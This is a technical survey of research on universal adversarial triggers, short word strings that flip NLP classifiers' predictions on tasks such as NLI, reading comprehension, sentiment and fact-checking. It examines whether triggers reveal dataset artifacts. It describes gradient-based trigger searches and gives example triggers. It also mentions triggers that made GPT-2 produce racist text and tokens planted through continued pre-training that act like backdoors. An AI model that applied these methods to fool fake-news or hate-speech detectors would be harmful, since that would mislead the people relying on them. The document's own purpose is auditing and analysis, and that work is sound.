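An unrestricted search on a sentiment classifier will find words such as "amazing", which express the target label. Wallace and colleagues therefore excluded a published list of sentiment words from their search. It then returned "zoning tapping fiennes", which lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. None of these words is a criticism of a film, so the model's reaction is clearly a mistake.

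Arockiaraj and colleagues ran the same search without excluding sentiment words and found "sucks lifeless lifeless", which cut accuracy on positive reviews to 9%. Drawing words at random and selecting among them by their actual loss worked nearly as well, producing "pointless sooooo lifeless", which cut it to 11%. These triggers are stronger than "zoning tapping fiennes" but reveal less about shortcuts, because a model that had learned the task properly would also treat "lifeless" as a sign of a negative review.

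A similar list is harder to write for NLI. Banning negation words, which can legitimately decide the label, would also rule out "nobody". The auditor would have to decide in advance which words a model may rely on, which is part of what the audit is meant to find out.

In *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims* (2020), Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein tried to avoid a fixed list. They attacked a RoBERTa model that decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or leaves it open. In the ordinary search, 8 of the 18 best triggers were negation words. Putting "none" in front of a true claim can make it false, and "refutes" is then the right answer. So they added a second term to the search, which rewards words that leave the claim's meaning unchanged according to a separate similarity model.

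With the new term, only one of the 18 best triggers was a negation word, but the attack was much weaker. On supported claims, the model's F1 score was 0.94 without a trigger, 0.06 with triggers from the ordinary search aimed at "refutes", and 0.70 with the meaning-preserving ones. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that the ordinary triggers worked partly because they changed what the claims meant. That is plausible, but some of the lost strength may come from the new search being more restricted, since the similarity model tends to select words close to the starting token.

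### Many triggers work equally well

Wallace and colleagues repeated their search from several random starting points and reached similar losses each time, which they took to mean that many effective triggers exist. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) ran the same search from 256 random starting points, but the triggers were no stronger or more natural.

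The word that the search ranks first is not necessarily the model's main shortcut. Another word with almost the same loss might point to a different artifact, or to none. An auditor therefore learns more from the full list of effective triggers than from the top result of a single run.

Restarts matter more when the search is harder. Cardoso and colleagues ran greedy coordinate gradient several times from the same starting text. The final activations typically differed between runs by about 20% of the strongest activation found in ordinary text, so a single failed run is weak evidence that no trigger exists.

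### Triggers that read like English

Song and colleagues wanted triggers that people would not notice. Instead of choosing words directly, they used a text generator that turns a list of random numbers into a phrase. At each step they changed the numbers to increase the classifier's loss on the correct label, but kept them close to their starting values so that the phrase stayed fluent. They repeated this from 256 starting points and ranked the results by attack strength and fluency combined.

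The fluent triggers were somewhat weaker. An eight-word fluent trigger lowered a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 89% to 27%, while one from the ordinary search lowered it to 16%. When raters saw the two kinds of trigger side by side, 78% found the fluent one more natural and 11% chose the other. But when raters judged texts individually, they found only 44% of the fluent triggers natural, compared with 83% of real text.

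Arockiaraj and colleagues kept the original search but restricted its candidates to part-of-speech patterns such as adverb, adjective, noun. They also penalised strings to which GPT-2 assigned low probability. The search produced "irredeemably disgusting garbage", which is readable but doesn't reveal a shortcut, because a phrase with that meaning should trigger negative predictions.

Fluent triggers can also be harder to interpret because they make statements. On SNLI, Song and colleagues found that "the man drowned in hospital and died in" reduced accuracy on neutral pairs from 87% to 3%. Few photo captions are compatible with a man drowning in hospital, so "contradiction" would often be a defensible answer. The phrase also partly reflects the text generator, which was trained on a separate billion-word corpus. A striking word in such a trigger may be there because the generator tends to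 produce it.

Cardoso and colleagues tested whether fluency helps people understand the texts a search finds. Three raters compared texts for 60 internal features and scored how clearly each text showed what the feature responds to. Adding a fluency penalty to greedy coordinate gradient made no significant difference to the scores. Texts that activated the feature more strongly were easier to interpret, with a correlation of 0.65. This last result may not carry over to triggers because, as Cardoso and colleagues point out, their search targets one specific feature, whereas many mechanisms inside a model can lead to the same output.

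### Searching without the data

The objective averages over a dataset, but an outside auditor may have only the model. Wallace and colleagues found that they could sometimes find triggers without inputs. To make GPT-2 produce racist text, they first optimised a trigger over tweets that stood in for users' messages. They then dropped the tweets and used only thirty racist statements, written by hand, as examples of the target output, with similar results. Later work, including MINIMAL, extends data-free searches to classifiers. An auditor can find a candidate trigger this way without real inputs, but still needs some to measure its attack success rate.

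## Trigger searches on models trained on human-written data

The main evidence that trigger searches find artifacts is a 2019 experiment on SNLI, in which Wallace and colleagues ran their search on two older NLI models. These were ESIM, a recurrent network that reads both sentences in order, and the decomposable attention model, which matches words in one sentence with words in the other. Both started from GloVe, a set of pre-trained word embeddings. The search used the average of the two models' gradients, so it tended to select words that worked on both. A third model, not used in the search, had the decomposable attention design but used word representations from ELMo, an early pre-trained language model.

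The table shows the percentage of SNLI test pairs that each model labelled correctly, first without a trigger and then with one word in front of every hypothesis.

| Correct label | Added word | ESIM | Decomposable attention | Same, with ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | (no word) | 89.49 | 89.46 | 90.88 |
| Entailment | nobody | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Entailment | sad | 1.51 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
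| Entailment | championship | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| Neutral | (no word) | 84.62 | 79.71 | 83.04 |
| Neutral | nobody | 0.53 | 8.45 | 13.61 |
| Neutral | sleeping | 6.06 | 15.84 | 28.86 |
| Contradiction | (no word) | 86.31 | 84.80 | 85.17 |
| Contradiction | joyously | 73.31 | 70.93 | 60.67 |
| Contradiction | inspiring | 78.00 | 65.83 | 70.56 |

Wallace and colleagues list the five best trigger words for each class. On entailed pairs, each word cut every model's accuracy to below 2%. On neutral pairs, accuracy fell to about 6% or less for ESIM and to 29% or less for the other two models. On contradictions, no word brought any model below 60%, probably because a fixed word can't make a hypothesis repeat its premise.

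For the decomposable attention model, they also report which labels the triggers produced. With "nobody" in front, the model labelled 99.43% of the entailed pairs as contradictions, and with "never" 95.90%. With "sad", "scared" or "championship", it labelled 94–98% of the same pairs as neutral. The five triggers for neutral pairs all made it answer mostly "contradiction". On contradictions, "joyously" raised the share of "neutral" answers from 10% to 29% and lowered the share of "entailment" answers from 5% to almost zero. None of the fifteen words made the model answer "entailment" more often.

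### Triggers compared with word counts

Wallace and colleagues then checked whether the triggers were artifacts. They ranked the words in SNLI hypotheses by PMI with each label, using the same smoothing as Gururangan and colleagues, and looked up the rank of ten triggers for each target label. "Nobody" had the highest PMI with contradiction. The other nine contradiction triggers, including "cats", "aliens" and "sleeping", were above the 97th percentile. Of the 30 triggers, 23 were above the 95th percentile, compared with the one or two expected by chance.

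Percentiles make the match look somewhat closer than it is. The top 5% of a vocabulary of about 28,000 words contains 1,400 words, and many of them may be only slightly more common with one label than with the others. For example, "not" is at the 96th percentile for entailment, although few people would call it a sign of entailment.

Five of the seven exceptions, "conspicuous" (22nd percentile), "environments" (31st), "exert", "abilities" and "calories", were triggers for entailment, the label that the search mostly failed to produce. When no single word works well, the search still returns the best words it has tried, and half of the entailment triggers had no strong link to the label. An auditor who saw the list without the attack success rates could mistake these words for shortcuts.

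The other two exceptions, "adoptive" (27th) and "underpaid" (75th), were triggers for neutral. The models may have generalised from artifacts to words with similar embeddings. "Siblings" and "brothers" are both in the top 1% for neutral, and "adoptive" belongs to the same topic. If so, "adoptive" does reflect an artifact, but someone who looked only at its PMI would miss this.

Wallace and colleagues also used words with a very high PMI for contradiction as triggers, putting them in front of entailed hypotheses. The decomposable attention model's accuracy fell to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked". The five triggers from the gradient search had lowered it to between 0.06% and 1.07%, so a simple word count produced triggers almost as strong.

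Someone with the SNLI training data could have learned nearly as much without a gradient search. Gururangan and colleagues had already listed "nobody", "sleeping" and "cat" in 2018. The new finding in 2019 was that models were extremely sensitive to such words, but ranking words by PMI, attaching the top hundred for each label, and counting the changed predictions could have shown this too. A search is more useful to someone who doesn't have the data, and it may also be more useful when the shortcut involves more than single words.

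### Reading comprehension

Wallace and colleagues tested that second case on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. A model answers each question by marking a stretch of the paragraph. They attacked BiDAF, which they chose for its simplicity. For each type of question, they chose a false answer, such as "new york" for "where" questions, and used the search to find the words around it. They put the whole string in front of every paragraph and counted a success only if the model returned exactly the false answer.

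For comparison, they built triggers from word counts. For each question type, they ranked the words found within four words of the correct answer by their PMI with that type, then drew surrounding words at random from the top ten. They repeated this 20 times and kept the trigger with the best average result across several models.

| Question type | False answer alone (% success) | With high-PMI words | With words from the search |
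|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| Who | 13.8 | 25.5 | 48.3 |
| When | 28.6 | 29.1 | 44.0 |
| Where | 16.9 | 19.9 | 46.7 |

Except on "who" questions, the high-PMI words added almost nothing to the effect of the false answer. Some words from the search did have high PMI, such as "because", which has the highest PMI of any word before the answer to a "why" question. But one trigger for "who" questions contained "how", which never occurs in the four positions before the answer to such a question. Wallace and colleagues conclude that simple word associations can't fully explain the SQuAD triggers.

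The comparison put the word counts at a disadvantage, however. The search tested many candidates in each position, while the word-count method used 20 random draws in random order. Order matters a great deal for some triggers. When Wallace and colleagues shuffled the words around the false answer, the average success rate of the "why" trigger fell from 31.6% to 1.7%, although that of the "where" trigger only fell from 42.9% to 34.8%. High-PMI words in a good order might have done considerably better.

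To find out what rule the triggers relied on, the researchers cut every question down to its question word, so that "When was the battle?" became "When?". The triggers succeeded on 100% of "who", "when" and "where" questions and 96% of "why" questions. The researchers concluded that the model largely picks an answer that fits the type of question. The test has a weakness, because "Where?" on its own has no correct answer, and "new york" is then as good as any other place in the paragraph. It is more convincing that, with the full questions, the words surrounding the false answer in the trigger worked about as well for other false answers. Replacing "new york" with "los angeles" gave a success rate of 49.2%. The surrounding words therefore make many different answers look right for the question type.

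Nobody could have inferred this rule from the triggers alone. One of the "where" triggers was "; into where : new york where people where where", which suggests a link with the question word but little else. Wallace and colleagues took the idea of shortening the questions from earlier research on SQuAD models. Some words in a trigger are also irrelevant to the rule. Deleting words always weakened the triggers on BiDAF, but on a version of BiDAF with ELMo, deleting some of them raised the success rate for "where" questions from 30.7% to 51.3%, so those words evidently helped only on the model used in the search.

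### Sentiment triggers

The sentiment triggers are even harder to explain. "Comedy comedy blutarsky" lowered accuracy on negative film reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. (Blutarsky is a character in the comedy *Animal House*.) After removing very common words and words like "film", Arockiaraj and colleagues found that "comedy" was among the three most frequent words in positive reviews. "Comedy" could therefore be an artifact, but Wallace and colleagues did not compare their sentiment triggers with word counts.

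They also attacked a sentiment model that builds its word representations from characters. Putting the string "u^{b" in front of positive reviews cut its accuracy from 89.1% to 51.5%. The training reviews are unlikely to contain this string, so the effect probably doesn't come from a learned word association. An audit would correctly report that the model is sensitive to the string, but a developer who then searched the training reviews for a cause would probably find nothing.

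### SNLI without the data

In *MINIMAL*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) dealt with the case where an auditor has the model but no data. They first built artificial inputs, called class impressions, by starting from a row of "the"s and repeatedly replacing words to make the model more confident in a chosen label. For SNLI they built 400 such texts, mostly strings of unrelated words, and ran the ordinary trigger search on them. The same search with real data used 9,000 validation examples.

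The triggers were just as strong. On entailed pairs that ESIM had labelled with 91% accuracy, "nobody", "no" and "mars" reduced its accuracy to 0.1% or less. They also worked on the decomposable attention model. When Singla and colleagues constructed hypotheses without premises, the search returned "monkeys", "zebras" and "cats", which reduced ESIM's accuracy to 0.7% or less.

The stated goal of these searches was to turn entailed pairs into neutral ones. But "nobody" and "cats" are words associated with contradiction, and in the experiment by Wallace and colleagues, "nobody" almost always produced contradictions. Singla and colleagues report only accuracy, so their searches may well have produced contradictions instead of neutral labels. The difference hardly matters to an attacker, but an auditor who looked up "nobody" among the words associated with neutral would find no match.

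Singla and colleagues conclude that mining the dataset and mining the model yield equivalent triggers. They cite the very high PMI percentiles of the words in the artificial texts. The examples they print, such as "naked" and "sleeping", are above the 99th percentile, but the averages for SNLI are only 68 to 71, where random words would average about 50. They also used a smaller smoothing constant than Wallace and colleagues, so the two papers' percentiles aren't directly comparable. Singla and colleagues' conclusion seems right for the strongest SNLI triggers, but it doesn't hold for SQuAD, at least not with the simple counts that Wallace and colleagues tried.

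### When the trigger changes the correct answer

Atanasova and colleagues pointed out that in fact-checking, a trigger can change the correct label. This objection is stronger for some SNLI triggers than for others.

The argument that a trigger changes the hypothesis's meaning is strong for "sad" and "championship". Suppose the premise says that a woman is selling bamboo sticks, and the hypothesis becomes "sad A woman is selling something". A cooperative reader might take this to mean that a sad woman is selling something. The premise doesn't say how she feels, so "neutral" is a reasonable answer, and the model gave that answer for 94% of entailed pairs. "Sleeping" has a similar problem, since a sleeping woman can't sell anything.

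The objection is weak for "cats". *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (Verma and Agarwal, 2024) gives one triggered pair in which the premise describes a youth kicking a football and the hypothesis reads "cats a funny human kicking." The correct label was neutral, but the model switched to contradiction. It is hard to think of a reading of "cats" that would make the youth's actions contradict the hypothesis. But in SNLI, 96% of the hypotheses containing "cats" are contradictions.

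Human labels for the triggered pairs could settle such cases. Wallace and colleagues did not collect any, but *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018) reports them for a related test, which added "and true is true" to the end of every hypothesis in the MultiNLI development set. Since the phrase is always true, it can't change the correct label, and in a check, human labels agreed with the original ones 91% of the time. The phrase nevertheless lowered the accuracy of six NLI models by about 17 points on average.

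A second version of the test ended in "and false is not true", which contains a negation, and lowered accuracy by about 23 points. Most of that drop therefore occurred without any negation. The negated phrase also led the models to wrongly answer "neutral" more often, not "contradiction" as the artifact would suggest. Naik and colleagues attribute this to the hypothesis sharing fewer of its words with the premise. This suggests another explanation for triggers like "championship", which may work partly because they add something the premise doesn't mention. Many other words would then work too. This explanation doesn't account for why "nobody" and "cats" produce contradictions.

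### Fact-checking models

Atanasova and colleagues trained their fact-checking model on FEVER, a dataset of claims paired with evidence from Wikipedia. Their best triggers for turning "supports" into "refutes" were "only", "nothing" and "nobody", each of which reduced the model's F1 score on supported claims from 0.94 to below 0.04. Triggers meant to turn "refutes" into "supports" only lowered the score from 0.85 to 0.75, so one direction was much harder than the other, as on SNLI.

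The negation triggers match a known artifact in the FEVER training data. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, had found that 83% of occurrences of "did not" are in refuted claims, as are 88% of "failed to" and 86% of "only ever". They attribute this to how annotators altered claims to make them false. A BERT model given only the claims and no evidence labelled 61.7% correctly, compared with 33.3% for always choosing one label.

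So the model might answer "refutes" because "nobody" makes the claim false, or because such words usually accompany refuted claims. Atanasova and colleagues had earlier tried to separate these explanations by adding a similarity term to the search, but this worked less well than the averages suggest. The similarity model scores unaltered claims at about 5.1. It still scored claims with "never" in front at 4.3, although the word can reverse their meaning. "Never" therefore remained among the triggers that were supposed to preserve meaning, and it cut the F1 score to 0.05. "Always", which also changes what a claim asserts, cut the score to 0.30 on supported claims.

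Their second approach answers the objection better. They had GPT-2 write complete claims that contained a trigger, and then had people label them. The fact-checking model's F1 score was 0.53 on claims with ordinary triggers and 0.64 on claims with meaning-preserving ones, compared with 0.87 on FEVER's own claims. So the model makes many mistakes even when people set the labels. It is less clear whether the triggers caused these mistakes, because Atanasova and colleagues did not test the model on GPT-2 claims without triggers. The annotators also often disagreed, and a third person had to decide the label.

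Schuster and colleagues used grammatical sentences instead of odd inputs. They took existing pairs of claim and evidence and, for each pair, wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence that stated the opposite fact. Each claim then occurs once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it, so its wording alone doesn't help predict the label. A BERT model trained on FEVER scored 86.2% on ordinary pairs and 58.3% on the new ones, where guessing would score 50%. Two annotators agreed with 94% of the labels they checked. Some of the new evidence is false (one text says that Magic Johnson never played for the Lakers), which may have confused a model pre-trained on Wikipedia. Still, the 28-point drop suggests that the model relied heavily on the claim's wording.

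### Whether any word would do

A search over a whole vocabulary always returns some words, so its results need to be compared with words chosen another way. Wallace and colleagues report no such comparison for SNLI, but Song and colleagues do. They generated 256 random strings of words, measured an ESIM model's accuracy with each, and kept the most effective one. The results for three-word strings were as follows.

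| Test examples | No trigger (% correct) | Best of 256 random strings | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, entailment | 89.76 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| SNLI, neutral | 86.52 | 17.43 | 0.06 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 79.83 | 61.48 | 47.20 |
| Positive reviews | 89.00 | 49.17 | 18.92 |
| Negative reviews | 82.57 | 32.79 | 9.10 |

Choosing among random strings worked practically as well as the gradient search on entailed pairs. Arockiaraj and colleagues found the same with single words. The best words from a random sample, "sisters" and "zombie", reduced accuracy on entailed pairs from 91% to below 1%. Even "spaghetti", a word they thought of themselves, reduced it to 20%. Very low accuracy on entailed pairs is therefore not enough to show that a trigger is special.

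This comparison can't show that the artifacts don't matter and that almost any word breaks these models, because random words include artifacts. Drawing 256 three-word strings gives 768 words, about eight of which will be in the top 1% by PMI for any given label. The best string may well contain one of these words. The words found by Arockiaraj and colleagues also suggest that artifacts matter, since "sisters" resembles the neutral artifacts "brothers" and "siblings", and "zombies" is one of the contradiction triggers reported by Wallace and colleagues.

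Verma and Agarwal avoided this problem with a different comparison, in which the random words weren't selected for their effect. They fine-tuned ELECTRA-small, a compact model with BERT's design but a different pre-training method, on SNLI. It learned the task well, reaching 89% accuracy. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports 89.3% for the same model and 57.7% for models that saw only the hypothesis. Verma and Agarwal searched for triggers on ESIM and tested them on ELECTRA, alongside words drawn at random from the SNLI vocabulary.

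Random words lowered accuracy on entailed pairs from 90% to 71%, while triggers lowered it to 26%. When a random word changed a model's answer, the new answer was usually "neutral", as one would expect if the models treat unmentioned content as a reason to answer "neutral". The clearest difference was on neutral pairs, where ELECTRA answered "contradiction" for 10% of those with a random word and 74% of those with a trigger. Words that push the model towards contradiction therefore appear to be uncommon.

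This comparison is incomplete. The random words had weaker associations with the labels than the triggers did, but Verma and Agarwal don't say that they matched the two groups by frequency. A model learns more about common words, and smoothed PMI can be high only for words that occur fairly often, so frequency alone could produce some overlap between triggers and artifacts. A better control would use words that are as frequent as the triggers but appear equally often with all three labels, and would select the strongest after as many attempts as the trigger search made. If those words produced far fewer contradictions than "cats" or "nobody", there would be much stronger evidence linking the triggers to the artifacts.

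The search has a clearer advantage over random choice when the trigger is longer and the target is difficult. On contradictions, Song and colleagues found that the five-word string "mammals tall beings interact near" cut accuracy from 80% to 13%, while the best of 256 random strings left it at 53%. Most of these are general words like those that workers used for entailments, and "near" was an entailment trigger that had failed on its own. The words' effects may add up, in which case a search for single words would miss a real sensitivity. But Song and colleagues report only accuracy, so some of the wrong answers could have been neutral rather than entailment. Their eight-word trigger was weaker, leaving accuracy at 23%, which suggests that the search had not found the best string of that length.

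### Retraining on the triggers

Verma and Agarwal also tried to repair their model by training it further on 6,000 SNLI examples, half of which had triggers in front of the hypothesis. Afterwards, its accuracy on triggered pairs was 90% for entailment, 88% for neutral and 92% for contradiction, about the same as on ordinary pairs. They concluded that the model had unlearned the spurious correlations.

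Another explanation is that the model learned a new shortcut. Verma and Agarwal's search produced different triggers for each class, so the test put words like "nobody" in front of entailed hypotheses, "cats" in front of neutral ones and "joyously" in front of contradictions. The first word therefore identified the correct label. If the retraining examples followed the same pattern, the model could have learned that an initial "nobody" means entailment. It scored higher with triggers than without them in all three classes, though by at most three points. Verma and Agarwal describe the triggers as uniformly distributed in the retraining data, which would rule out this explanation if it means that every trigger word occurred equally often with every label. Testing the model with "nobody" in front of contradictions would help show whether this happened.

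Even without this problem, retraining may only teach a model to ignore particular strings. Naik and colleagues retrained a simple recurrent model on MultiNLI after adding a copy of every example with "and false is not true" added to the end. Its accuracy on hypotheses with that phrase rose from 51% to 69%. When the hypotheses ended in "and green is not red" instead, its accuracy was only 49%.

A stricter test is to search for triggers again after each repair. Arockiaraj and colleagues did this with a sentiment classifier, alternating between searches and retraining for 100 rounds. In the best version, accuracy on negative reviews under attack rose from 3% to 49%, so triggers still fooled the model about half the time. The researchers infer that the original weakness came from the dataset. But their searches for this task had returned words such as "captivating", which are legitimate signs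 of a positive review. To resist those triggers, the model had to learn to discount evidence it should normally use, so the gain in accuracy is weak evidence that the original training data were flawed.

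## Whether a trigger comes from fine-tuning: comparisons of architectures and training stages

A trigger may work on a fine-tuned model because of the fine-tuning data, what the model learned during pre-training, or its architecture. The 2019 experiment on SNLI offers a little evidence. The trigger "nobody" fooled the model with ELMo and both models with GloVe embeddings, so a quirk of GloVe is an unlikely explanation. To learn more, researchers have to change one of the three possible causes and keep the others fixed.

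### Architectures and embeddings

Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts*, trained three kinds of classifier: an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes words in order; a CNN, which detects short patterns of neighbouring words; and a single layer of self-attention, the core mechanism of transformers such as BERT, in which each word's representation depends on all the others. They combined each classifier with embeddings learned from scratch, with pre-trained GloVe and FastText embeddings, and with the output of BERT.

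The datasets were SST-2 (film reviews), Yelp (reviews of businesses) and AG News (news stories on four topics). The search looked for three words that would make the classifier label positive reviews as negative, and for words that would make it label news stories as business. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Dataset | Classifier | From scratch | GloVe | FastText | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
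| SST-2 | LSTM | 53 | 43 | 85 | 43 |
| SST-2 | CNN | 100 | 100 | 100 | 25 |
| SST-2 | Self-attention | 43 | 100 | 100 | 16 |
| Yelp | LSTM | 55 | 81 | 58 | 16 |
| Yelp | CNN | 100 | 91 | 100 | 24 |
| Yelp | Self-attention | 15 | 97 | 98 | 10 |
| AG News | LSTM | 30 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| AG News | CNN | 100 | 88 | 100 | 4 |
| AG News | Self-attention | 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that self-attention models are less vulnerable to triggers than LSTMs and CNNs, and that triggers reflect artifacts only in LSTMs and CNNs. The first conclusion holds for news stories and for embeddings learned from scratch. But on reviews with GloVe or FastText embeddings, the self-attention model was more vulnerable than the LSTM in all four comparisons, and about as vulnerable as the CNN.

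The embeddings seem to matter at least as much as the architecture. On Yelp, switching the self-attention model from its own embeddings to GloVe, with the same reviews and architecture, raised the trigger's success rate from 15% to 97%. Triggers also tended to work best on models with the same embeddings as the model used to find them. A Yelp trigger found on the LSTM with GloVe was 73% as effective on the self-attention model with GloVe as the trigger found on that model itself, but it had no effect on the self-attention model with FastText.

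On SST-2, by contrast, triggers kept 70–100% of their strength when transferred between GloVe and FastText models. This could be because they exploited something in the shared reviews, but a weakness common to both sets of embeddings could also explain it.

### Whether these triggers match the data

To compare the triggers with artifacts, Li and colleagues ranked the words in each dataset by their PMI with the target label. Some of the trigger words are clearly artifacts of the kind an audit should find. "Quickinfo," for example, occurs 1,813 times in AG News, always in business stories, and appears to be left over from a web link.

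The ranks mean little because rare words dominate them. "Horrible" occurs 4,158 times in the Yelp data, 4,136 of them in negative reviews, yet it ranks only 311,571st out of 746,663 words. Most of the words above it are probably rare ones that happen to occur only in negative reviews. Smoothing would have pushed these down the list. "Horrible" is also a legitimate sign of a negative review.

The SST-2 counts are hard to reconcile with the stated target, the negative class. "Refreshingly", a trigger for the CNN, supposedly occurs in that class 10 times out of 10, and "mess", a trigger for the self-attention model, once out of 30 times. These counts would make sense if they referred to positive reviews. But then "mess" would occur in negative reviews 29 times out of 30, and the self-attention model's trigger would match the data after all.

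Li and colleagues also added the five words with the highest PMI to SST-2 reviews, one at a time. The success rates were 10–20% for the LSTM, 10–50% for the CNN and zero for the self-attention model. This may be only weak evidence that self-attention resists artifacts. Thousands of SST-2 words seem to tie for the highest PMI, so the five may well be rare words that a model could learn little about.

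Even if the result is right, it doesn't apply to fine-tuned transformers. Li and colleagues froze all the pre-trained parameters to keep information about the training data out of them, and trained only the small classifier on top. They say that large models need separate tests. In a fine-tuned transformer, many layers of self-attention adapt to the task data. Verma and Agarwal's triggers still made ELECTRA, one such model, misclassify SNLI examples, so self-attention doesn't reliably protect a model from artifacts.

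The result would also be less reassuring to an auditor than "robust" suggests. If triggers can flip every prediction of a self-attention model without matching any artifact in the training data, searching such a model for triggers will mostly produce false alarms about that data.

### Triggers found before fine-tuning

In *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) searched for triggers on RoBERTa-large before any fine-tuning. They hid words in Wikipedia text and looked for short strings that made the model less likely to predict the hidden words. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa for six classification tasks and added the strings to the inputs.

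Their classifiers used prompt-based fine-tuning, which keeps the fill-in-the-blank format of pre-training. To classify news stories, for instance, the researchers put "It was ___." before each one and trained the model to fill the blank with "real" or "fake". They used only 16 training examples per class for most tasks, and 64 for fake reviews and fake news.

One of the strings, "Videos Loading Replay", caused a false report that Barack Obama had resigned to be classified as real instead of fake, and an abusive tweet as harmless instead of hateful. Across the six tasks, the best set of triggers changed an average of 49.9% of the predictions that had been correct. An attack counted as successful if any of three triggers changed the prediction, so a single trigger would succeed less often. Under the same rule, three random strings succeeded 17.7% of the time on average.

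The table compares these results with a test on conventional classifiers, which have a new output layer. All figures are attack success rates in percent for five-token triggers.

| Task | Prompt-based, random words | Prompt-based, search | Conventional, random words | Conventional, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 17.7 | 36.0 | 11.0 | 14.6 |
| Fake news | 12.8 | 61.8 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Hate speech | 29.2 | 51.1 | 6.4 | 10.0 |
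| Film reviews (IMDB) | 8.1 | 43.7 | 8.1 | 10.5 |
| Film reviews (SST) | 33.0 | 62.6 | 10.8 | 12.0 |
| News topics | 5.6 | 43.9 | 3.0 | 5.8 |

The wording of the prompt made a large difference. On news topics, the standard deviation across four prompts was 38 points, almost as large as the average.

Because the search ended before fine-tuning began, the fine-tuning data can't explain why RoBERTa reacts to these strings. If an auditor found "Videos Loading Replay" by searching the finished fake-news classifier, they probably wouldn't find the cause in its few training examples.

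Xu and colleagues think that RoBERTa learned spurious correlations from badly cleaned web pages. Strings such as "Email Cancel Send" and "Details DMCA Share" do look like fragments of web pages, but the researchers rely on that resemblance and did not trace the strings to the pre-training text. The same triggers also had an average success rate of 41% on classifiers built from BERT-large. BERT's pre-training text consisted of books and Wikipedia, so debris from crawled web pages is unlikely to be the whole explanation. (Some of the 41% may be due to the disruption that any odd string causes, since there was no comparison with random words on BERT.)

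A sensitivity inherited from pre-training can survive fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues continued RoBERTa's pre-training so that six rare tokens, such as "cf", each produced a fixed internal output. After prompt-based fine-tuning on clean data, these tokens had success rates of 98–100% on all six tasks.

Conventional classifiers were much less vulnerable. They predict the label from an internal summary of the text instead of by filling in a blank, so Xu and colleagues used RoBERTa before fine-tuning to find strings that changed this summary as much as possible. After fine-tuning, these strings changed 9.3% of correct predictions on average, compared with 7.0% for random words. The strings may have lost their effect because fine-tuning had substantially changed the summary.

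This result doesn't rule out inherited triggers in conventional classifiers, because the test used a different search and different strings, and a better search might succeed. But Xu and colleagues found that their triggers weakened on prompt-based classifiers as the number of training examples grew. Both findings suggest that a model inherits more when fine-tuning changes it less. A conventional classifier fine-tuned on SNLI's 570,000 pairs is therefore less likely to have inherited its triggers than a classifier trained on 32 film reviews.

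### Transfer between models and tasks

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) found that triggers transfer inconsistently between open chat models, even within the same model family. But triggers can transfer very well between tasks within a single model. In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) found that one string can change most of a general-purpose decision model's decisions on several different tasks.

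If a trigger works on unrelated tasks, it probably doesn't come from an artifact in any one task's data. A trigger that works on several models is harder to interpret, because the models may share fine-tuning data, pre-training data or an architecture, and often share all three.

### Alcohol, smoking and drug use in clinical notes

Inherited shortcuts can also involve ordinary words. In *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave language models the social history section of clinical notes and asked them to classify the patient's drug use as current, past, or none/unknown. They counted a false positive when the model reported drug use but the note documented none. The table gives the false positive rate in percent, depending on whether the note also recorded current or past drinking or smoking.

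| Model | Drinks | No recorded drinking | Smokes | No recorded smoking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, not fine-tuned on the notes | 66.2 | 28.8 | 61.1 | 29.8 |
| Llama 8B, not fine-tuned on the notes | 73.1 | 37.4 | 74.1 | 33.7 |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned on the notes | 32.4 | 12.2 | 36.4 | 7.3 |

Sakib and colleagues emphasise the comparison between the untuned 70B model and the fine-tuned 8B model, which differ in size as well as training. Comparing the two 8B rows isolates the effect of fine-tuning, which reduced false positives in every group. The original tendency to produce them therefore can't have come from the fine-tuning data.

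It is less clear whether fine-tuning weakened the shortcut. For smoking, the gap between the two groups of notes fell from 40 to 29 percentage points. But false positives were about twice as common in smokers' notes before fine-tuning and five times as common afterwards. The model became more accurate overall, but a larger share of its remaining errors involved smokers.

Deleting the alcohol words from the notes lowered the 70B model's false positive rate from 66.2% to 55.2% for drinkers and from 28.8% to 25.2% for other patients. Most of the gap between the two groups remained, and other details in drinkers' notes, such as smoking, may account for part of it. A trigger search that returned "alcohol" would identify a real influence on the model but miss much of the pattern.

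Sakib and colleagues suspect that during pre-training, the models learned society's assumptions about substance use. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) calls this general problem "transferred pre-training bias". Sakib and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but they did not examine the pre-training data. Their results show only that the tendency existed before fine-tuning on the notes.

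### When fine-tuning makes the model worse

In NLI, fine-tuning can make a model rely on a shortcut that it hardly used before. Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) tested RoBERTa-large on HANS in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*. HANS is a set of sentence pairs in which the hypothesis repeats words from the premise, whether or not the premise entails it. Without fine-tuning, the model answered 62.6% of HANS correctly. After prompt-based fine-tuning on 512 MultiNLI examples per label, its accuracy rose from 51.1% to 84.3% on MultiNLI but fell to 54.8% on HANS. In one part of HANS, it labelled all the entailed pairs correctly but fewer than 10% of the others, so it was answering "entailment" almost every time.

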